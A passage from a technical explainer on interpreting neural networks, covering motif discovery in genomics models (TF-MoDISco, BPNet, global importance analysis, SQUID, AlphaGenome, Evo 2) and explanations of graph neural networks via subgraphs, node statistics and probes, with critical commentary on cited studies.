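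The program starts with a score for every letter of every sequence, which can come from any attribution method. It works better if it also receives hypothetical scores, which estimate what the three absent letters would have scored at each position. For gradient × input, the gradients can serve as hypothetical scores, because an absent letter has a gradient even though its input value is zero. Suppose a site has an A at some position, and the gradients there are 0.8 for A, 0.7 for T and −0.5 for both C and G. The hypothetical scores show that T would score almost as high as A, so the program can treat a site with T as similar.

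Next, the program cuts out high-scoring stretches, called seqlets. It adds up the scores in a sliding window and sets a threshold by comparing the totals with those from shuffled sequences, or with an estimated noise distribution if no shuffled sequences are available. By default, at least 3% of all windows pass the threshold, so the program returns some seqlets even if few windows stand out from the noise. From the windows that pass, it takes the one with the highest total, extends it on both sides, discards other windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeats until none are left. If the model makes several predictions, the program groups the seqlets by which predictions they raise or lower.

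It then measures how similar the seqlets are. A quick comparison of the short letter patterns they contain finds the 500 nearest neighbours of each seqlet, and a slower one compares their scores. The slower comparison tries different alignments and both strands, because a motif on the opposite strand appears backwards with complementary letters, so that GATA reads TATC. For two lists of scores $u$ and $v$, the similarity is

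$$J(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(u_i v_i) \, \min(|u_i|, |v_i|)}{\sum_i \max(|u_i|, |v_i|)}.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues first used correlation, but a single large score can dominate it. Their example compares the scores $(-1, -1, -2, 4, -1, -1, -1)$ with two other lists:

| Compared with | Positions that agree | Correlation | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.98 | 4/11 |
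| (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1) | 6 | 0.87 | 7/11 |

The list that agrees at six positions scores higher under $J$, but correlation ranks it below the list that agrees at one. $J$ is safer because scores on single seqlets are noisy and it depends less on one large value.

A standard clustering algorithm then groups similar seqlets without a preset number of groups. Within each group, the program starts with the highest-scoring seqlet, adds the others one by one at the best-fitting alignment, and averages the scores at each position. It trims ends that few seqlets cover and repeats the clustering with the improved boundaries. Finally, it splits groups that contain two distinct patterns, merges near-duplicates and breaks up groups with fewer than 30 seqlets.

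Researchers name a motif by comparing it with a database of known motifs. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024), for example, uses the program TOMTOM to find the closest match in the JASPAR database. A match usually identifies a family of proteins rather than a single protein. *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* (2025) notes that proteins in the same family have very similar motifs, so its assignments of motifs to proteins still need experimental validation.

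The database is also no longer independent of neural networks, because *JASPAR 2026* adds a collection for 240 human transcription factors that its curators built with BPNet, DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. They required support from separate laboratory experiments, which matters because two networks trained on similar data could agree on a pattern caused by a flaw in that data.

### What averaging discards

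In the table of four sites, GATA scores higher in sites 1 and 3 than in sites 2 and 4. Suppose this is because sites 1 and 3 have a partner motif ten letters away. The G's average contribution of 0.7 then describes neither kind of site, and the motif omits the partner and its distance. The final A averages 0.2 because it contributes 0.4 in half of the sites, but the average would be the same if it contributed 0.2 in all of them.

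Rare variants of a motif can disappear. If an unusual form occurs at only 25 sites, its group is too small to keep, so the program moves those seqlets to the most similar remaining motif, or drops them if none is similar enough. Adding 25 unusual sites to 1,000 ordinary ones changes the frequency of any letter by less than 2.5 percentage points, so a reader would not notice them.

Researchers can recover some of this information by scanning the sequences' letter scores for each motif on their list and recording where it occurs. These positions also give the distances between motifs.

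### BPNet and the spacing of Nanog sites

Avsec and colleagues applied these steps to the proteins Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 in mouse embryonic stem cells. They mapped the binding sites with ChIP-nexus, an experiment precise enough to show the outline of a bound protein letter by letter, and found reproducible binding in 147,974 regions of 1,000 letters each. They then trained a convolutional network, BPNet, to predict from a region's letters how much of each protein binds there and at which positions.

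On chromosomes excluded from training, BPNet predicted the positions of strong binding about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It predicted the total amount of binding less well, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.94 between repeated experiments.

TF-MoDISco found 51 motifs in the network's DeepLIFT scores. Eighteen had frequency matrices more than 40 letters long, and most of these overlapped known repeats, mainly the remains of viruses that had copied themselves across the genome. The copies share nearly all their letters, just as the four sites in the table share the C, but the contribution matrices highlighted only the short stretches that affected predicted binding. The other 33 motifs looked like ordinary binding sites, and the researchers chose 11 to represent them. Scanning the regions for these 11 produced 241,005 sites, and about half of the regions had at least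 three.

To study how the spacing between motifs affects binding, Avsec and colleagues placed motif A in random DNA and recorded the height $h_A$ of the binding peak the network predicted. They then added motif B at a distance $d$ and recorded the new height $h_{AB}$. The ratio $h_{AB}/h_A$ measures how much B increases the predicted binding at A. A Sox2 motif within 35 letters of a Nanog motif raised the predicted binding of Nanog, but the Nanog motif did not raise that of Sox2. Replacing motifs in real sequences with random letters gave a similar pattern with smaller effects.

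Counting which distances between motifs are common in the genome would have been misleading. Of the 1% most frequent distances, 83% came from the viral repeats, which keep their ancestor's spacing whether or not it affects binding.

The effect of a neighbouring motif on Nanog rose and fell regularly with distance. A Fourier transform of the average contribution scores around Nanog motifs gave a period of about 10.5 letters, which is one turn of the DNA double helix. Part of the pattern came from A and T letters beside the motif, which contribute strongly when present. The frequency matrix did not show this part because these letters are not unusually common there.

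The same period appeared in the distances between Nanog motifs in the genome and in the measured binding of Nanog. This suggests that Nanog binds best when the relevant motifs are on the same side of the DNA helix. Nanog proteins on the same side might touch each other, or Nanog might prefer the outward-facing side of DNA wrapped around a nucleosome, the protein spool that packs DNA in cells.

The researchers tested some of the predictions by editing the DNA of living cells. They chose one region with a Sox2 motif, a Nanog motif and periodic Nanog binding, and changed two letters in one motif or the other. They then measured binding in three independently edited cell lines for each change.

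| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 (TTG to AGG) | lost at the motif | almost lost near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog (TGA to GGC) | no noticeable change | lost at the motif, reduced around it |

These results match BPNet's predictions, including the one-way influence of Sox2 on Nanog. They are stronger evidence than a database match, because the edited sequences were new and the cells could have responded differently. But they come from a single region, and the edits destroyed motifs rather than moving them. Testing the 10.5-letter period directly would require shifting a motif by about five letters, to the other side of the helix, and measuring whether binding falls.

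### Inserting a motif into other sequences

Clustering cannot test whether a motif affects the model, because it only rearranges attribution scores. If the scores are wrong, the motif will be wrong too. In global importance analysis, which Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, introduced, researchers insert a motif into many background sequences and run the model on each one with and without it. If $x_n$ is background $n$ and $x_n^{m}$ is the same sequence with motif $m$ written over the letters at a chosen position, the motif's global importance is

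$$I(m) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[ f(x_n^{m}) - f(x_n) \big].$$

This is an intervention on the model's input, and such evidence matters for faithfulness in general. It also measures the effect of the whole motif at once, without assuming that the effects of the individual letters add up.

Koo and colleagues applied it to ResidualBind, a network that predicts how strongly proteins bind to short pieces of RNA, which uses the letter U where DNA uses T. They trained a separate copy for each of 244 experiments. For the protein RBFOX1, they inserted every possible six-letter pattern into the middle of 1,000 background sequences. The pattern with the highest importance was UGCAUG, the motif known from earlier experiments. The importance of versions of the motif with one letter changed also correlated with binding strengths measured in the laboratory.

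Inserting several copies of UGCAUG raised ResidualBind's prediction by about the same amount per copy, unless two copies were very close together. The exception makes physical sense, because two proteins can get in each other's way. ResidualBind therefore mostly adds up motif matches, as older methods do, but it predicts binding better. Koo and colleagues think this is because it also accounts for spacing and context.

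Context mattered for another protein, VTS1, which binds its motif where the RNA folds into a hairpin. The researchers designed sequences that fold this way and inserted the motif into either the hairpin's loop or its paired stem. Predicted binding was higher when the motif was in the loop, although the network received no information about folding beyond the sequence itself. Averaging over random backgrounds would have mixed the two cases.

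Global importance also showed that, in nearly all the experiments, predicted binding depended on how many G and C letters were near one end of the RNA. Koo and colleagues do not know why, but they note that many steps in the laboratory procedure could have caused this. The insertion test shows that the network uses the pattern, but the pattern may come from how researchers collected the data rather than from the proteins.

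### Backgrounds that already contain a partner

The result of an insertion also depends on what else is in the background. Suppose a model outputs 1 or 0 depending on two motifs, A and B. The table gives the global importance of A in backgrounds that lack A, when none, half or all of them contain B.

| Backgrounds with B | Model needs both motifs | Model needs either motif |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
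| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

The same motif can thus appear essential or irrelevant. With B in half of the backgrounds, the two models even give the same result. They can be told apart by using backgrounds without either motif and inserting A, B or both:

$$I(A, B) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[ f(x_n^{AB}) - f(x_n^{A}) - f(x_n^{B}) + f(x_n) \big].$$

This interaction is 1 if the model needs both motifs, −1 if either is enough and 0 if their effects simply add up.

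Koo and colleagues warn that patterns which persist across the backgrounds can distort the result. Shuffling the letters of real sequences removes most partner motifs, but the shuffled sequences may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to them may be uninformative. The researchers therefore compared seven kinds of background: one with the average letter frequencies at each position, two with shuffled sequences, and four with real sequences at different levels of binding. All seven led to the same conclusions.

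That agreement may not carry over to genomic DNA. The RNA experiment used sequences designed to be as varied as possible, while many of the regions in the BPNet study contained several motifs. For genomic data, Koo and colleagues suggest using sequences without binding as backgrounds. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, a study of plant transcription factors, did this for motifs from TF-MoDISco, inserting the best example of each motif at five positions in 1,000 such sequences and averaging the changes in the prediction. Averaging over positions makes the result less dependent on one location, but it also hides any positional preference.

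### Different models give different lists

A list of motifs describes a particular model and its task. *ChromBPNet* (2025) explains networks that predict DNA accessibility, or how easily proteins can reach the DNA. TF-MoDISco found 41 to 60 motifs in each of five human cell lines after duplicates were merged. The researchers checked the motifs by inserting them into background sequences and looking at the average predicted profile around each one.

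*Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (2025) reports that, in mouse stem cells, networks trained on protein binding yielded the Nanog motif but a network trained on accessibility did not. Nanog may bind without making the DNA much more accessible. A motif's absence from a network's results is therefore not evidence that the protein doesn't bind.

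Clustering seqlets from two models together makes the models' motif lists directly comparable. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* (2026) does this for two networks that predict accessibility in immune cells. The newer network, bpAI-TAC, learns from measurements at single letters, and 23 groups of motifs appeared significantly more often in its scores than in those of the older AI-TAC. However, the researchers compared the networks on 1,082 sequences chosen because bpAI-TAC predicted them better. bpAI-TAC would be expected to use more of the relevant motifs in such sequences, so the comparison helps to explain its advantage there but does not show that it recognises more motifs overall.

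### Noise from one-hot inputs

Motifs are only as good as the letter scores, and gradient-based scores have a problem specific to one-hot inputs. The four numbers at a position always add up to 1. Training data never show the network what happens when all four rise together, so its response to such a change is arbitrary. The gradient nevertheless includes this response. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove it by subtracting the average of the four gradients at each position $l$:

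$$G_{l,a}^{\text{corrected}} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4} \sum_{b} G_{l,b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ stand for letters. Suppose the gradients for A, C, G and T are 5, 4, 4 and 3. If the sequence has a C there, gradient × input gives the position a high score of 4. But replacing the C with a G would make no difference according to these gradients, and replacing it with an A or a T would change the output by only 1. The corrected gradients are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the C scores 0. The differences between letters stay the same, and only the shared part disappears.

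To see how common the problem is, the researchers measured the angle between the gradient and the changes that keep the sum at 1. In the example above, this angle is 80°. In networks trained on artificial sequences, it exceeded 60° at about 5–15% of positions and 30° at about 20–40%. Networks trained on real binding data gave similar results. On the artificial sequences, where the researchers knew which motifs determined the label, the correction made the maps from all four gradient-based methods tested more accurate.

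For integrated gradients, the effect depends on the baseline. If the baseline's four values also add up to 1, as background letter frequencies do, then subtracting a constant $\mu_l$ from the average slopes changes the total score of position $l$ by

$$-\mu_l \sum_a (x_{l,a} - x'_{l,a}) = -\mu_l (1 - 1) = 0.$$

Completeness therefore still holds. Majdandzic and colleagues used a baseline of zeros, for which the correction changes the total by $-\mu_l$, so the corrected scores no longer add up to the difference from the baseline's output. However, that output was already arbitrary, because four zeros do not represent a valid position.

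The correction also matters for TF-MoDISco, whose hypothetical scores are often gradients. A large component shared by the gradients for all four letters at a position would make every letter look favourable. In-silico mutagenesis does not need the correction because it tests only valid sequences. Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction to gradient-based maps but caution that it removes only this source of noise.

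### Surrogates fitted to mutated sequences

Another way to reduce noise is to fit a surrogate to the network's outputs on many mutated versions of a sequence. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, call their version SQUID. It generates 100,000 variants of a sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits the model

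$$u = \theta_0 + \sum_{l,a} \theta_{l,a} \, x_{l,a}, \qquad \hat{y} = g(u),$$

where $\theta_{l,a}$ is the effect of letter $a$ at position $l$ and $g$ is a smooth curve fitted at the same time. The values of $\theta$ serve as the letter scores. A further part of the model describes how widely the network's outputs scatter around $\hat{y}$.

The curve $g$ is the main difference from LIME, which would use $u$ itself as the prediction. Suppose every mutation in a binding site divides the output by five. The output falls from 1 to 0.2 with one mutation and to 0.04 with two, so the first mutation lowers it by 0.8 and the second by only 0.16. A linear surrogate has to assign each mutation one fixed effect and fits neither case well. If $g$ is an exponential curve, each mutation lowers $u$ by the same amount and the fit is exact.

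In the network that Seitz and colleagues examined, almost any combination of two or more mutations in a seven-letter site for the transcription factor AP-1 reduced the output to near its background level. For one sequence, a linear surrogate explained 58% of the variation in the network's output, and SQUID explained 86%.

The researchers then compared maps of 50 places in the human genome that contain the same AP-1 site. SQUID's scores for the site and its surroundings varied less from place to place than those of LIME, in-silico mutagenesis or plain gradients. Tests with other proteins and two other networks, including BPNet, mostly gave the same result. Lower variation is not necessarily better, because a site's effect can depend on its neighbours and a method that smoothed over such differences would also look consistent. But SQUID also improved predictions of how single-letter mutations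 change a sequence's activity, which smoothing alone would not explain.

SQUID can also be combined with insertion. Seitz and colleagues placed mutated copies of the Nanog motif in random DNA and ran BPNet on them, and the surrogate again showed the 10.5-letter pattern beside the motif. For sequences containing both a Nanog and a Sox2 motif, they fitted surrogates that included terms for pairs of letters. These surrogates showed how the interaction between the motifs changes with the distance between them, which a single averaged motif cannot show.

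*Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAM, which computes an attribution map for each of 100,000 mutated versions of one sequence and clusters the entire maps. All versions have the same length and alignment, so each cluster preserves the positions of its motifs.

In SEAM's analysis of a fruit-fly sequence, one cluster contained a single-letter change that turned an activating AP-1 site into a site for a repressor, TTK, and greatly reduced the predicted activity. In another cluster, two changes moved the AP-1 site three letters to the right with almost no loss of activity. SEAM also splits the scores into a part that changes when mutations break motifs and a diffuse background that stays nearly constant. In one human promoter, this background followed the density of G and C letters. Each analysis covers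 only one sequence and its close variants, so SEAM, unlike TF-MoDISco, does not produce a list of motifs for a whole genome.

### AlphaGenome

Longer inputs make motif analysis harder. AlphaGenome's million-letter input has three million possible single-letter changes. One prediction takes just under a second on a modern processor, so testing every change in one input could take about a month. In *AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues therefore used in-silico mutagenesis on short stretches of interest.

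Around one exon (a segment of a gene that cells keep in the finished RNA), the highest scores fell on known motifs for splicing, the process that joins exons together. Other maps showed that the network had learned, without labelled examples, the signal that marks where an RNA molecule ends. To explain a mutation's effect, the researchers compared maps of the sequence with and without the mutation. For mutations with large predicted effects on accessibility or protein binding, the maps generally showed a change in a known motif, such as that of the transcription factor NF-κB or SPI1.

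These maps show that AlphaGenome responds to known motifs, but not which other patterns it uses. Changing one letter at a time can also miss redundant motifs. If a sequence has two copies of a motif and either is enough to produce the prediction, damaging one copy leaves the prediction almost unchanged, so both copies score close to zero.

Google DeepMind has since extended the approach to the entire human genome in the AlphaGenome Atlas, a collection of scores for single-letter changes. For the newer AlphaGenome 2, Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* still describes scoring a mutation by comparing the predictions with and without it. With the atlas, researchers no longer have to choose a few stretches of DNA in advance, but they still have to group the scores into motifs, and single-letter changes still miss redundant copies of a motif.

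*Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (2024) presents CREME, a method that alters whole regulatory elements in the input of Enformer, an earlier network for long sequences. CREME identifies elements that raise or lower a gene's predicted activity and measures how they interact, but it does not show which motifs within those elements are responsible.

### Motifs inside Evo 2

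Researchers can also look for motifs in a network's internal activations. The model Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of DNA from many species, without labels for binding sites. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network used in TimeSAE, on activations from layer 26 of Evo 2. Each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary is a feature that researchers can try to interpret.

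Some of these features match known motifs. They activate on short patterns in human promoters (the regions where genes begin) that closely resemble the binding sites of known transcription factors. Others respond to larger units, such as the boundaries between exons and introns, the stretches that separate exons.

The matches depend on how the researchers searched. Mukherjee, in *Contrastive feature search*, explains that they started with a biological concept and looked for features that were more active where it occurs, instead of picking a feature and asking what it represents. This method finds known biology efficiently, but it doesn't show how many features have no known counterpart. With a large dictionary, some features will also match a concept by chance, so a match needs checking on sequences not used in the search.

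*Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* (2025) reports similar findings for Borzoi, which predicts gene activity from DNA. Some features from sparse autoencoders trained on its early layers match motifs of proteins that bind DNA or RNA, and others match transposable elements, which are sequences that copy themselves around the genome. BPNet's long frequency motifs also came largely from such elements. We can't tell from activity alone whether a feature that is active on an entire element reflects a binding site within it or just the repeated sequence.

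A match between a feature and a motif does not show that the network's predictions depend on the feature. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the feature and check whether the predictions change as they do when they damage the motif in the DNA.

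## Node statistics and subgraphs

Explanations of graph models use two kinds of readable feature, subgraphs and node statistics. A subgraph is a selection of the graph's nodes and edges, such as a ring of atoms in a molecule, so a program can delete the rest of the graph and run the model again. Node statistics, such as degree, summarize the graph but can't be converted back into it, so a model that expects a graph cannot run on them.

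### Subgraphs as explanations

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, looks for a small subgraph that is enough to produce the original prediction. It searches only the part of the graph that can send messages to the node in question. If $Y$ is the prediction, $G_S$ a subgraph and $X_S$ the features of its nodes, the goal is to maximise their mutual information:

$$\mathrm{MI}\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S, X_S).$$

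Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant for a trained model, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the model's prediction least uncertain. A limit on the subgraph's size keeps the explanation short.

Trying every subgraph is impossible, because 100 edges allow more than $10^{30}$ selections. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

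$$-\log P\big(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big),$$

where $A$ is the table of edges, $M$ a table of learned numbers and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. Penalties favour few edges and weights close to 0 or 1, and a threshold then removes the weak edges. During the search, the model runs on graphs with partial edges, which an ordinary graph does not have.

A second mask selects node features. The program replaces masked features with values drawn from the data, because setting a feature to zero would have no effect if its value were already close to zero, even if that value mattered.

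Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs in which planted patterns determine the labels. It identified the patterns up to 43% more accurately than the methods they compared it with. In real data, it picked out rings and NO₂ groups in molecules and star shapes in Reddit discussions.

A mask over single edges can cut a ring in half, leaving a fragment that chemists have no name for. *MotifExplainer* (Yu and Gao, 2022) avoids this by choosing among graph motifs, small subgraphs that recur across many graphs, much as DNA motifs recur across sequences. For molecules, it divides the graph with the established algorithms RECAP and BRICS. For other graphs, it treats each cycle as a motif, merges cycles that share more than two nodes, and counts each remaining edge as a separate motif.

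To explain the classification of a whole graph, their program runs the network's earlier layers on each motif separately, which gives a list of numbers $m_j$ for motif $j$. The whole graph gives a similar list $h$. The program then computes

$$s_j = m_j^{\top} W h, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad h' = \sum_j \alpha_j m_j,$$

and trains $W$ so that the network's classifier gives the same answer for $h'$ as for $h$. The explanation consists of the motifs with the largest weights $\alpha_j$.

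Restricting the choice to motifs makes the search faster and the result easier to name. However, a motif on its own receives no messages from the rest of the molecule, so $m_j$ can differ from what the network computes for the same atoms within the molecule. The weights are also positive, so they cannot show that a motif is evidence against the prediction. Because they add up to 1, some motif always receives a substantial weight when there are only a few.

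Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, also work with chemical units, masking whole substructures. *MAGE* (2024) explains a class instead of a single prediction by assembling motifs into new, chemically valid molecules that represent what the network associates with the class.

### Five node statistics

The example of Ana and her friends introduced three of these statistics: degree, clustering coefficient and betweenness. For a node $u$ with degree $k_u$ and $e_u$ edges among its neighbours, the clustering coefficient is

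$$\frac{2 e_u}{k_u (k_u - 1)}.$$

A node with fewer than two neighbours has no pairs of neighbours, so software usually returns 0 for its clustering coefficient. When several shortest paths connect two nodes, each path counts as an equal fraction in the betweenness calculation.

PageRank imagines a walker who moves along a random edge with probability $q$, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random node. It is the share of time that the walker spends at each node. Xie and Ying (2021), in *Fea2Fea*, give the formula for a graph with $N$ nodes:

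$$\mathrm{PR}(u) = \frac{1 - q}{N} + q \sum_{v \text{ next to } u} \frac{\mathrm{PR}(v)}{k_v}.$$

Eigenvector centrality also gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores, but without the jumps and without dividing by the neighbours' degrees:

$$c_u = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{v \text{ next to } u} c_v.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the graph's spectral radius, which is the largest eigenvalue of the table of edges. Only the ratios between the scores matter, so one can set the highest score to 1.

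These statistics depend on different amounts of the graph. In *Towards Understanding and Evaluating Structural Node Embeddings*, Jin, Heimann and colleagues (2021) describe degree and clustering as local, since a node's immediate surroundings determine them. Betweenness depends on paths between all pairs of nodes. PageRank falls between local statistics and betweenness, because distant nodes affect it less than close ones.

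### Why no statistic can be switched off alone

Nodes A, B and C form a triangle, and a fourth node, D, is attached to C. The four people in the earlier example form the same shape, with Ana in the place of C. The table shows how removing the edge between A and B affects each statistic.

| Statistic | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2 → 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Clustering coefficient | 1 → 0 | ⅓ → 0 | 0 |
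| Betweenness | 0 | 2 → 3 | 0 |
| PageRank | 0.25 → 0.17 | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.85 → 0.58 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.58 |

Removing the edge between A and B lowers both nodes' degrees and sets every clustering coefficient to zero. It also raises C's betweenness, because the shortest path from A to B now runs through C. D's PageRank changes too, although D is not next to the missing edge. If a model's output changes after this edit, any of these statistics could be the cause. A program can remove one frequency from a sound without changing the others, but it cannot change a clustering coefficient without changing other node statistics.

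Different graphs can also have the same node statistics. In a ring of six nodes and in two separate triangles, every node has degree 2 and PageRank ⅙. Adding the clustering coefficient would distinguish these two graphs, but no statistic can distinguish two nodes if swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. Jin and colleagues call such nodes automorphically equivalent.

Studies that use node statistics therefore seldom delete anything and instead look for relationships between the statistics and what the model computes. The four approaches below look for these relationships in different places.

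### Rules over statistics that the model receives

The relationship is easiest to study when the statistics are part of the model's input. *ARM-Explainer* (Sharman and Hassini, 2025) examines a network used to find the largest clique in a graph, which is the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other. The network scores each node by how likely it is to belong to this clique. A simple program then builds a clique by starting with the highest-scoring node and adding others that are connected to every node chosen so far.

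Earlier work had given the network three statistics for each node: clustering coefficient, the logarithm of the degree, and eccentricity, which is the distance to the farthest node. Sharman and Hassini trained one version with these and another with ten, which included betweenness, eigenvector centrality, the number of triangles and the spread of the neighbours' degrees. They used social networks from Twitter and the larger, denser BHOSLIB and DIMACS benchmark graphs. They left out eccentricity for the benchmark graphs because every node had the same value.

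To explain the network, they sorted the nodes of each graph into fifths by each statistic and by the network's score. They then used FP-Growth, a standard data-mining algorithm, to search for rules of the form "if X, then Y". A rule's support is the share of nodes with both X and Y, and its confidence is the share of nodes with X that also have Y. Its lift is the confidence divided by the overall share of nodes with Y, so a lift of 1 means that Y is equally common with or without X.

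The search produced 60 rules, and the researchers reported the eight with the highest lift. These are the four that predict a network score in the top fifth:

| Graphs | Statistics given | Condition | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2 | lowest fifth by degree | 50% | 2.50 |
| Benchmark | 9 | highest fifth by spread of neighbours' degrees | 49% | 2.45 |
| Twitter | 3 | highest fifth by degree | 28% | 1.41 |
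| Twitter | 10 | highest fifth by number of triangles | 33% | 1.64 |

The first rule's confidence of 0.499 and lift of 2.497 imply that 20% of the nodes counted were in the top fifth. The calculation must therefore have covered all nodes, although Sharman and Hassini write that they kept only those with scores in the top or bottom fifth. The rule is thus informative, whereas a confidence of 50% would be no better than chance if only those two fifths were counted. Its support of 8.5% means that it accounts for fewer than half of the top-scoring nodes.

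That rule is also surprising because the network's training rewards it for choosing well-connected nodes. The network preferred high-degree nodes on Twitter but low-degree nodes on the benchmark graphs. Sharman and Hassini take this difference as a sign that their method finds what matters in each dataset, but the preference for low degrees could also be a mistake by the network. With nine statistics instead of two, the median size of the cliques it found rose from 29.5 to 36, and the largest gains came on graphs where degrees vary widely. In one of these, the clique grew from 20 nodes to 46. A preference for low degrees may have misled the network there, but the rule alone does not show whether that preference helped or hurt.

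The rules describe which nodes score highly, but not which inputs caused the scores. Because the node statistics are inputs here, researchers could test whether one of them affects the scores by changing its column and leaving the edges unchanged. The altered values would no longer match the graph, but the network would still run.

### Matching embedding dimensions to statistics

Many graph methods first turn each node into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar nodes close together. Other programs then use the embeddings for tasks such as predicting missing links. The individual numbers, or dimensions, have no obvious meaning. In *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024) try to describe these dimensions with node statistics.

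For a node with embedding $y$ and a list $f$ of statistics, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they compute what they call the Explain matrix:

$$E = \frac{y f^{\top}}{\lVert y \rVert \, \lVert f \rVert}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the product of dimension $i$ and statistic $j$, divided by a constant. Shafi and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how much the statistic defines the dimension.

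In explanations for a well-known friendship network from a karate club, degree and a related centrality measure stood out for the club's president and its instructor. For an ordinary student, eccentricity and the average degree of the neighbours stood out. This fits their roles, since the two leaders had many friends and the student was connected to people who had many.

However, the matrix describes one node at a time, and a relationship between a dimension and a statistic can only appear across nodes. If a dimension is 0.9 for every node, it carries no information about degree. Its product with degree is still high for the best-connected node, so the matrix entry looks like a strong link. The karate-club result may partly reflect the leaders' high degrees, whatever their embeddings contain. Correlating each dimension with each statistic over all nodes would avoid this problem.

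Shafi and colleagues also developed XM, which adds two penalties to the training of an embedding, one to favour matrices with few large entries and one to favour dimensions with different explanations. They measure success by the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is a common stand-in for the number of independent patterns in the matrix. For one method on an email network, the norm fell from about 8 to 1.6. Across all datasets, link-prediction accuracy stayed within 2% of the original on average.

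All rows of $E$ are multiples of the same list $f$, so the matrix contains a single pattern and its nuclear norm is exactly 1. Rescaling the entries to the range from 0 to 1, as the researchers do, can raise the norm but adds at most one more pattern. The formula therefore does not support their conclusion that two patterns can now approximate a matrix that used to need eight. The lower norm may still mean the heatmaps have fewer large entries and are easier to read. But XM produces a new embedding, so its explanations do not apply to the one people used before.

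The choice of statistics also limits what such an explanation can express. In a graph made of two identical cliques joined by a bridge, degree and clustering are the same on both sides. Shafi and colleagues could distinguish the sides only after adding positional features, such as the number of steps to a chosen node.

### Probing hidden states

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's hidden states, the intermediate numbers its layers compute. In *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024) trained linear probes to predict statistics of nodes and whole graphs. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

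In their first test, Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues used 2,000 artificial graphs. Each has a random part with one or two shapes attached: a three-by-three grid of nodes, or a "house" made of a square and a triangle. The network has to recognise graphs that contain both shapes. The grid contains four squares, the house contains one and the random part contains none, so only graphs with both shapes have five squares. The researchers expected networks to learn to count squares.

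The researchers tested three common designs, GCN, GIN and GAT. GIN was the most accurate and classified every test graph correctly. Probes also predicted the number of squares from GIN better than any other property, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.93. Across models, the best probe score rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99. The researchers concluded that the results confirmed their hypothesis.

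The design of the dataset weakens this conclusion, because the number of squares determines the label. If half of the graphs have both shapes and the rest divide evenly between grids and houses, a hidden state that contained only the correct label would give an $R^2$ of 0.58. Two late layers of the GAT scored only slightly higher, at 0.64 and 0.63. A more accurate network will also tend to have a higher probe score, whatever strategy it uses.

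GIN's higher scores could also come from the difference between the number of edges and the number of nodes. The random part of each graph is a tree, which has one edge fewer than it has nodes. If a single edge joins each shape to the tree, the graph has three more edges than nodes with a grid, one more with a house and five more with both. A network could find the label from this difference without detecting any squares. With the same mix of graphs, the difference alone would predict the number of squares with an $R^2$ of 0.93, as high as the best score in the study. The probe therefore cannot show whether GIN detected squares or used this difference.

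A probe can find information the task does not require. In one GIN layer, a probe predicted the number of triangles with an $R^2$ of 0.89, although knowing that number is neither necessary nor sufficient to determine the label.

The second test used ClinTox, a set of 1,491 drug compounds labelled as toxic or non-toxic. After the network pooled its node states into one state for the whole molecule, the best-predicted properties were average degree (0.81) and spectral radius (0.74). Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues relate these to chemistry, since degree reflects how many bonds an atom forms and spectral radius may reflect stability. But in the final layer, the score for spectral radius fell to 0.07 and the probe for average degree did not converge, so the layer closest to the prediction had almost no linear relationship with the properties meant to explain it.

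A probe's score also depends on how researchers prepare the states. Probes predicted the number of atoms with an $R^2$ of up to 1.00 before pooling, but the score fell to 0.41 after it. Molecules differ in size, so before pooling the researchers joined the states of all atoms into one long list and filled the end with zeros. A probe can estimate the number of atoms from how many zeros were added, even if no single atom's state contains that information.

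### Comparing similar and dissimilar nodes

Papanikou and Pitoura (2026), in *TACENR*, explain a node's embedding as a whole instead of one dimension at a time. They ask which properties make other nodes' embeddings similar to it or different from it. For a node $v$ with embedding $z_v$, the method takes four steps:

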